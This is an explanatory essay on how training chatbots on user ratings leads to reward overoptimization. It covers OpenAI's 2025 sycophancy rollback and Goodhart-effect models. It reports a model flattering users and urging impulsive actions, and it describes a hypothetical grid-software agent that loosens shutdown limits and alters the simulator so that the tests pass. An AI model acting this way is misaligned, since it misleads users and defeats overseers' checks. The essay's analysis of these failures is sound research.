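According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small changes to its training process separately and then combines them in one model. During reinforcement learning, it scores responses on several criteria, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

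*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Four employees said one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

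OpenAI also does what it calls a "vibe check," in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Members of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good results from users against the impressions of a few employees, and it gave the user results more weight.

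The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one person mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential." OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to GG, a version from late March, and the rollback took about 24 hours. GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem. But GG was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

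A larger A/B test would probably not have stopped the release. HH had already done well with a small number of users, and OpenAI concluded that its tests lacked the signals to detect sycophancy. The full release exposed the problem within three days because many more people were using the model and could compare their experiences in public.

The people who complained were not a random sample of users either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that the average user disliked HH. By withdrawing a version that had won its A/B test, OpenAI accepted that users could prefer a version that was not better for them.

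### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI reported as fact that it had added the thumbs reward, seen good A/B test results and launched despite some testers' doubts. It was less certain about why the model had become sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

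Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary reward subtracts one point for flattery, and each of three new signals adds 0.4 points. If only one new signal is added, a flattering answer still loses 0.6 points overall and training makes flattery rarer, so an engineer who tested the signals one at a time would find nothing wrong. When all three are added, a flattering answer gains 0.2 points and training makes flattery more common.

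Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's account, because giving ratings more weight leaves other rewards with less influence. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version trained the same way without the thumbs reward, which would settle the matter.

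The flattery in the March version suggests that the new reward wasn't the only cause. Ratings could still have played a part before April, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of how the company teaches its models.

The accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, a dedicated test might have prevented the release by identifying the problem. But if the employees are right, some staff already knew about it, and a test would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on a bad result.

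### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Soon afterward, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These measures make it easier to stop a sycophantic model from being released, but they don't make training less likely to produce one.

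By August 2025, OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback," according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), but it didn't explain how. It wrote that it cared less about clicks or time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said it tracks how often people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

This reasoning has some force, because a flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up within seconds, while someone who keeps getting bad advice may eventually stop asking for it. But HH had also made users more likely to return daily. When OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their difficulties may have led to the heavy use rather than the reverse, but either way, frequent use wasn't a reliable sign that they were doing well.

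GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December 2025, seven months after the rollback, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he wanted to improve ChatGPT partly through better use of "user signals," which include one-click feedback.

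The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In explaining it, OpenAI also points to a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. This doesn't settle how much weight ratings should get, because OpenAI can regard a thumbs-up or a return visit as evidence of benefit. In January 2026, OpenAI was still adjusting ChatGPT to observed preferences, shortening GPT-5.2's thinking time.

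### Who rates, and when

Ratings come from a small and unusual part of chatbot use. At Meta, hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and they often came at the end of a conversation. Someone who got a correct answer about a tax form might have closed the app without rating it.

Suppose emotional conversations make up 10% of a chatbot's messages, and people give hearts to 0.5% of the responses in them and about 0.056% of the responses in all other conversations. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as at Meta, but half the hearts come from a tenth of the messages. If the number of users grows tenfold and they behave the same way, the company gets ten times as many hearts, and half still come from emotional conversations.

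A missing heart is also hard to interpret. About 900,000 examples in Meta's training set had no heart, and the reward model learned to score responses like these lower. Some of the responses were probably bad, but many must have satisfied people who never use the button. Useful answers that rarely inspire affection therefore get much the same labels as useless ones. This may be one reason the reward model was poor at recognizing factual answers.

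A company can correct some of the skew if it knows its source. Suppose users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 1% of responses about relationships and 0.1% of responses about code. The company can count each rating on code ten times, so that each topic's influence matches its share of traffic. This is more practical with more users, because 10,000 responses about code would provide only about ten ratings, while 10 million would provide about 10,000.

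Meta similarly adjusts the mix of conversations for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues limit any one character to 3% of the sample and require at least 10% of it to be first turns. This keeps popular characters and long conversations from dominating the training data.

But reweighting by topic can't correct for differences within a topic between people who rate and people who don't. If programmers who enjoy praise press thumbs-up more often than those who only want working code, counting each rating ten times also multiplies that preference by ten. The company would need to find out what the programmers who didn't rate thought, for example by asking a random sample of them and getting most to answer.

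Return visits don't have this skew, because everyone in an A/B test either comes back or doesn't. But they are weak evidence of which response affected a user's decision to return, so a company that wants to train on individual responses still has a reason to use the ratings.

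## More feedback data and random error in the learned reward

Suppose a company's raters are a random sample of its users, and what they approve of is good for them. The reward model will still make mistakes, because the company trains it on a limited number of ratings and then uses it to score responses that nobody has rated. More users can reduce these mistakes by supplying more ratings.

### Selecting for luck

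These mistakes lead to regressional Goodhart. In the simplest case, a predicted rating is the sum of two independent parts:

proxy = approval + noise

The earlier formula for the real part of a measured gain then becomes:

gain in approval = gain in proxy × Var(approval) / (Var(approval) + Var(noise))

The fraction is the slope of the straight line that best predicts approval from the proxy, which equals their covariance divided by the proxy's variance. Independent noise adds to the proxy's variance but doesn't affect the covariance, which is therefore Var(approval). The formula is exact if approval and noise are both normally distributed.

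Suppose approval has a variance of 1 across responses, and the random error in the learned reward also has a variance of 1 after 1,000 ratings. With 10,000 ratings, the error variance falls to 0.1, as it does when a simple statistical model learns from independent ratings. The company always picks the response with the highest learned reward out of 1,000.

| Ratings | Noise variance | Predicted gain | Real gain | Share that is real |
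|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 3.2 | 3.2 | over 99% |

As ratings accumulate, the predicted gain falls and the real gain rises. The real gain is 3.24 (the average maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws) times the correlation between proxy and approval. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives this correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the noise variance divided by the approval variance. With 10,000 ratings the correlation is 0.95, so increasing the number of ratings to 1 million raises the real gain by only about 5%. To gain much more, the company would have to draw more responses and so apply more optimization pressure.

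Independent noise of this kind can't cause overoptimization. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, for normal distributions, noise correlated with approval can't either, as long as it varies less than approval does.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and defined the better response as the one this "gold" model scored higher. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the results. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

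For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

Here a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly that rate falls with further optimization. The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain reaches its peak of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, which is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 1,400 responses. If more data lowered b to 0.15, the peak would move out to 11 nats and the gain there would rise to 1.67.

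The researchers chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 responses and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well. They interpret a shortfall in *a* as mostly regressional Goodhart and attribute *b* mainly to extremal Goodhart, because heavy optimization produces responses unlike any in the training data, and the proxy is less reliable on those.

More data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on this task. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and training four times on the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so repeating old comparisons was no substitute for adding new ones. The 2,000 threshold may be specific to this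 setup, since other results within OpenAI suggested that larger reward models need fewer comparisons to do better than chance.

The gold model's labels contained no random error, but the proxies were smaller than the gold model. Some of the proxies' mistakes may have come from limited capacity, which extra data can't fix.

### The best of many normal draws

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues provide a rule for the gain itself. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and the KL budget K is the largest KL divergence from the original model that the company allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

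√(min(ln M, K))

Their proof starts with a large pool of possible responses. Each response's approval is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The company has learned nothing about the others, so choosing one of those is no better on average than choosing at random. It can do better than random only by choosing among the responses it has compared, and at most about 2pM of those suit the prompt.

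The chance that a single normal draw lies more than h above the average falls roughly as exp(−h²/(2σ²)). The best of N draws tends to be near the height where this chance is 1/N, which is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Because the chance falls so steeply, even a large increase in N raises the best draw only a little.

The KL budget sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), the bound for normally distributed scores from earlier. The lower of the two limits applies:

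gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a company can get close to this ceiling. With M comparisons, it can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, so 10,000 comparisons fully rank 141 responses. For each prompt, it then chooses the highest-ranked suitable response. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the gain for large datasets is at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, the company can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win. It then needs more data to get as close, but the gain grows at the same rate.

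### What a thousand times more data supports

A company that goes from 10,000 comparisons to 10 million has a thousand times as much data, but if the gain grows as √(ln M), it rises by about a third (a factor of √(7/4), or 1.32). The full formula also depends on p, the share of compared responses that are useful for a given prompt.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 100% | Ceiling if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
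| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.9σ |
| 1 million | 5.4σ | 4.5σ |
| 10 million | 5.8σ | 4.9σ |

The ceiling rises by 30% in the middle column and by 52% in the last, so extra data helps more when each comparison is relevant to fewer prompts, but the return still diminishes quickly.

These ceilings also assume a large enough KL budget. With K fixed at 8 nats, about what best-of-n uses with 8,192 responses, the gain can't exceed 4σ. Additional comparisons then stop raising the ceiling at about 1,500 if p is 100%, or about 150,000 if p is 1%, unless the company also allows more KL.

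Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing K in step with ln(pM). Each tenfold increase in comparisons then allows K to rise by another 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates. A company misses some of the possible gain if it raises K more slowly than this and risks overoptimization if it raises K faster.

A growing user base can increase optimization pressure in this way, but only if the company decides to optimize harder. Extra comparisons make it worthwhile to weaken the KL penalty or draw more candidates, so a company that follows the advice will do so as it grows.

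Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, so a company can't use this advice to choose a starting K. It would have to find the best K for one amount of data, for example by asking people to rate responses from several versions with different amounts of optimization, and then adjust K as the data grow.

### The test with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a small language model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

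They then applied best-of-n selection to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n, which is the best result the company could get from the data if it stopped optimizing at the right moment. They fitted four curves to these peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
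|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference. The largest proxy, trained without noise, gave an R² of 0.972 for √(log M). Replacing best-of-n with a method that approximates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty gave similar results.

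The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it distinguishes much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. The √(log M) form fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies trained without noise, but the two forms fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

The difference between √(log M) and log M growth hardly matters at realistic scales. Suppose both curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, and the gain rises by one unit between those points. By 10 million comparisons, the √(log M) curve predicts a further rise of 0.45 units and the log M curve a rise of 0.56. Most of the gain comes from the early comparisons in both cases. The fitted curves included a free constant, so they support the slowing growth but don't directly confirm the increase of one third.

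### How far the result carries over to users

Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in this experiment, because it assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, and every response in the test was new. The proxies could only have done well by generalizing from the responses they had seen. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this ability. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

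The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. In a live chatbot, 600 ratings might come from 600 different prompts. Because the number of prompts grew with M, the results combine the effect of more feedback with the effect of more varied feedback. If a company's new users ask much the same things as its existing ones, their ratings may add less than the curve suggests.

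The gold model is also a very convenient rater because its preferences stay the same and, in the noisy version, its errors were independent, so they averaged out. Gao and colleagues note that their synthetic setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between the labels people give and what they want. The setup here leaves it out too.

The theory assumes that approval is normally distributed, but the gold scores weren't quite normal. For four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square-root relationship between gain and KL is exact when rewards are normal, and that it is otherwise only an upper bound under certain conditions. In the paper's tests, best-of-n came close to the best possible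 gain for each amount of KL, while three common training methods fell well short. A KL budget chosen with best-of-n therefore won't necessarily suit a company that retrains its model.

Nobody has tested the curve on the hundreds of millions of ratings that a large chatbot could collect. Work with millions of real preferences gives mixed results. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models trained on about 15 million pairs of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, using the votes on each post. With more data, the models steadily improved at recognizing flawed answers, but not at predicting preferences on some tests based on judgments by people or by GPT-4. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million preference pairs did not improve on the initial reward model until the researchers filtered and corrected the data. Large real datasets evidently have problems that averaging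 doesn't remove.

### Collecting new data after each update

The theory also assumes that the company chooses which responses to compare before it knows anything about their quality. Live services often collect on-policy data instead, so the next comparisons involve responses that the latest update has already improved.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much this can help. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on choices from a simulated rater, a larger reward model trained on human feedback. In the standard version, all the responses came from the original model. In the new version, the researchers updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the latest language model wrote 16 responses, and the rater compared the two whose ranking was most uncertain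 according to a set of 100 small reward models.

The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the standard one achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices it would match the standard method with a billion. This is a long extrapolation, and even a thousandfold reduction in the choices needed may improve the chatbot only modestly, because under the √(ln M) rule a billion choices support just 22% more gain than a million.

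Gao and colleagues worked out why fresh data should help. For reinforcement learning, their curve has ln d in place of d, so the gain is d × (a − b × ln d). If a company covers the same total distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gain rises by b × d × ln k under this formula. Each reward model then scores only responses fairly close to those it was trained on, which limits the damage from extremal Goodhart. The rounds do not reduce the regressional shortfall in a. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

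A service that retrains every few hours could therefore gain more from its feedback than the ceiling for a single fixed dataset suggests, because that ceiling applies to one round of learning and a large user base can supply enough data for many.

### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

A company can also reduce the effect of random error without collecting more ratings, for example by training several reward models (an ensemble) and combining their scores. A response that one model overrates by chance will usually get lower scores from the others.

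In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They used a larger reward model as the gold standard and flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. The gold score still eventually fell when they optimized for the average of the five scores, but not when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models, even when choosing the best of 12,500 responses. Final performance was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model.

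With reinforcement learning, these cautious scores prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Using an ensemble also added to the benefit of more training data. This makes sense because five models trained on the same comparisons share any random errors in those comparisons, and only new data can correct them.

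The penalty for disagreement works differently from the discount in the regressional formula, which leaves the ranking unchanged and, as *Embedded Agency* points out, adds no information. A pessimistic estimate instead discounts uncertain responses more. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the discount for normally distributed uncertainty:

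pessimistic score = average score − variance / (2w)

Here w is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose w is 1 and one response has an average score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another averages 2.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their pessimistic scores are about 1.9 and 1.2, so the company picks the first response even though the second has the higher average. In the general version of the formula, a very large w gives the plain average and a w close to zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble.

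The discount is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. The models can also agree and still be wrong.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula for how far averaging can go. If J models each have an error variance of s², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

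s² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

They also had five reward models choose among 32 answers per problem on grade-school math, where correctness is easy to check. Averaging the five models' scores clearly reduced how much they overrated the chosen answers, but it raised the share of correct choices by only about 3 percentage points compared with single models. Averaging led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly did better.

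Making the models more different helps somewhat. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, worked with real human preferences and trained 25 reward models per task. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with separate pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models resisted overoptimization better than ensembles that differed only in their final training, though they still failed where all the members made the same mistake.

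Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the reward models are right on average, optimizing for their mean score approaches the result of optimizing for true approval as models are added, and the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models. They also prove that if the models share an error, adding more leads just as reliably to the result of optimizing for that error. Disagreement among the models doesn't indicate whether they share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that the scores alone can't reveal one, so a company needs some outside evidence of quality.

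## More feedback data when the ratings are biased

If a company has enough ratings for its reward model to predict approval perfectly, the company can end up more reliably with answers that are worse for users, as in the restaurant example. Whether users end up worse off depends on how the benefit to them changes as approval rises.

### A gap that widens while benefit rises

Suppose approval and benefit are both normally distributed across a chatbot's possible answers, with a correlation of 0.6. An answer one standard deviation above average in approval is then, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above average in benefit. The table gives the gains, in standard deviations, when the company always picks the answer with the highest approval.

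| Candidates | Gain in approval | Gain in benefit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The gap and the benefit both roughly triple from the first row to the last. A company that looked only at approval would overestimate the improvement by two-thirds, but users would still gain from every increase in optimization pressure. This is regressional Goodhart with a stable bias instead of random clicks. Collecting more ratings also helps users here, because measuring approval more accurately also means measuring benefit more accurately.

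### Benefit that peaks and then falls

Now suppose that users approve equally of quality and flattery, and that flattery does little harm in small amounts and a lot in large ones:

approval = quality + flattery

benefit = quality − 0.25 × flattery²

Quality and flattery are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Negative flattery is harshness, which also does harm. Flattery of 1 reduces the benefit by 0.25 units, and flattery of 4 reduces it by 4 units.

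Selecting for approval raises quality and flattery by the same amount, because approval gives them equal weight. If an answer's approval is z standard deviations above average, its expected quality and flattery are each z/√2, and its expected benefit is

z/√2 − (z² + 1)/8

The gain from quality grows in proportion to z, but the loss from flattery grows with the square of z, so the net benefit peaks at a z of about 2.8.

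| Candidates | Average quality, and average flattery | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 0.35 |

The peak comes at around 300 candidates, or 4.7 nats of KL divergence. Beyond it, the company is overoptimizing, although the answer selected from a million candidates is still better for users than one picked at random. Users would be better off without selection only above about 200 million candidates.

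Across ordinary answers, the correlation between approval and benefit is 0.67 in this model, compared with 0.6 in the first. A company that checked only this correlation on a random sample of answers would therefore trust approval more in the model where optimizing it eventually does damage.

Suppose the learned reward also contains random error. As in the earlier example of selecting for luck, the error's variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, and after 1,000 ratings it equals the variance of approval.

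| Ratings | Benefit with 100 candidates | Benefit with 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

More ratings make users better off when the company considers 100 candidates, but cut the benefit by more than half when it considers a million, because random error had been keeping it from finding the most flattering answers. The company could avoid this loss by considering only about 300 candidates, but approval keeps rising past that point, so it would need some measure of benefit to know when to stop. If it optimized harder as ratings accumulated, which makes sense when approval is the goal, it would eventually pass the point where users benefit most.

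### Costs that rise faster than approval

Benefit peaks in the second model because the harm from flattery grows with the square of flattery. If each unit of flattery instead reduced the benefit by a fixed amount, c, the expected benefit of the selected answer would be (1 − c) × z/√2, which keeps rising if c is below 1 and falls from the start if c is above 1. In a model like this, benefit rises and then falls only if the harm from flattery grows faster than the approval it brings.

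Benefit can also fall from the start, as in the restaurant example, where users preferred the worse of two answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such cases by treating the reward as a weighted average of an answer's true value and a spurious feature that raters like. A small bias can then decide the outcome when two answers are close in true value. Suppose the criticism of the restaurant plan has a true value of 0.6 and scores 0 on the spurious feature, while the praise has a true value of 0.4 and scores 1. If true value gets 80% of the weight, the reward is 0.48 for the criticism and 0.52 for the praise. If a chatbot starts out giving each answer half the time, the average true value of its answers is 0.50. With a KL penalty weighted at 0.1, training raises the share of praise to 60%, and the average true value falls to 0.48. With a weight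 of 0.01, the share reaches 98% and the average falls to 0.40.

Real flattery does reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a language model rewrite answers from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference grew to 11 points when users also stated a false belief, and this increase of roughly 4 points reflects extra agreement with the user.

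Training on colder rewrites caused no similar loss, and most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warmth itself therefore seems to have caused the errors. The training didn't use ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that users' feedback leads to the same result. But warmth also earned Meta's chatbot more hearts. The main tests compared each original model with only one warm version, so they don't show whether each further increase in warmth adds more errors than the last.

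### Heavy tails

Users may like some of their favorite answers almost entirely for reasons unrelated to benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a score equal to benefit plus an error. If the score measures approval perfectly, the error is approval minus benefit.

The outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If training makes such answers appear once in every thousand, the average score rises by about 1.5 points. The KL divergence from the original chatbot is only about 0.013 nats, because the chatbot behaves as before 99.9% of the time. The normal distribution isn't heavy-tailed. If scores were normally distributed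 with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.16 points.

The company could get the same 1.5 points by producing answers with an error above a million once in every million answers, which would use only about 0.00003 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. If benefit isn't heavy-tailed, it then stays at about its original level. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because such a small divergence adds almost no penalty.

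"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means an enormous gain in score with no benefit, rather than harm to users. The proof shows only that such behavior is possible, not that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of benefit, and benefit has no upper limit, then benefit grows without limit as the company relaxes the KL penalty. Without independence, answers with higher scores can be worse on average. Suppose a score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because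 about 97% of them are mediocre answers that scored high by chance.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores of ordinary chatbot answers looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, whereas heavy tails would allow a large increase with little divergence. They therefore suspect that the overoptimization measured by Gao and colleagues came from a dependence between error and benefit.

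The share of users who press thumbs-up can't be heavy-tailed, because it can't exceed 100%. Time spent is more likely to have extreme values, since a few people may talk to a chatbot for whole days. A company that optimizes average minutes of use would have more reason to worry about this mechanism than one that optimizes the share of good ratings.

### Goods that the ratings leave out

Ratings may also omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the omitted goods compete for resources with the ones an AI system optimizes. In its example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system optimizes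 only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is harder still.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and the other two goods at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system increases revenue and engagement quality at the expense of the other two, the total first rises, because the goods it optimizes were in short supply. The total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If the system continues until the other two reach zero, revenue and engagement quality rise to about 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1, less than at the start.

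Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing a fixed objective that omits any good eventually leads to a loss of this kind, whatever else the objective includes. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if more of a good adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall very low. In the example, none can fall below zero, which limits the damage. The proof also assumes that the system optimizes its objective completely. A company that stopped early could keep the initial gain.

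For a companion chatbot, the limited resource might be the user's time. Someone who spends an evening with the chatbot can't spend it with friends, and may still rate every reply highly.

The designer can avoid the loss by updating the objective as conditions change, each time including the goods that add the most value for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that total value then rises, provided the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between updates. A company would find this hard to do for friendships, because the effect on them might not show for months.

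### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable AI agent rewarded only for outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If its reward depends on preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests, it could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be safer, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

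They derive the minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that the objective must contain to avoid a catastrophe:

bits ≥ KL(s ‖ b) / p

Here s is the value the outcome must reach to count as safe, and b is slightly above the expected value from an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. KL(s ‖ b) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The last term, p, is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. If s is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

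A large service could collect that much, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can carry up to one bit. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions of outcomes. At a billion one-bit ratings a day, collecting a million terabytes would take about 22 million years. Biased ratings would provide even less information about benefit, with a rating that matches what is good for the user only 60% of the time carrying about 0.03 bits.

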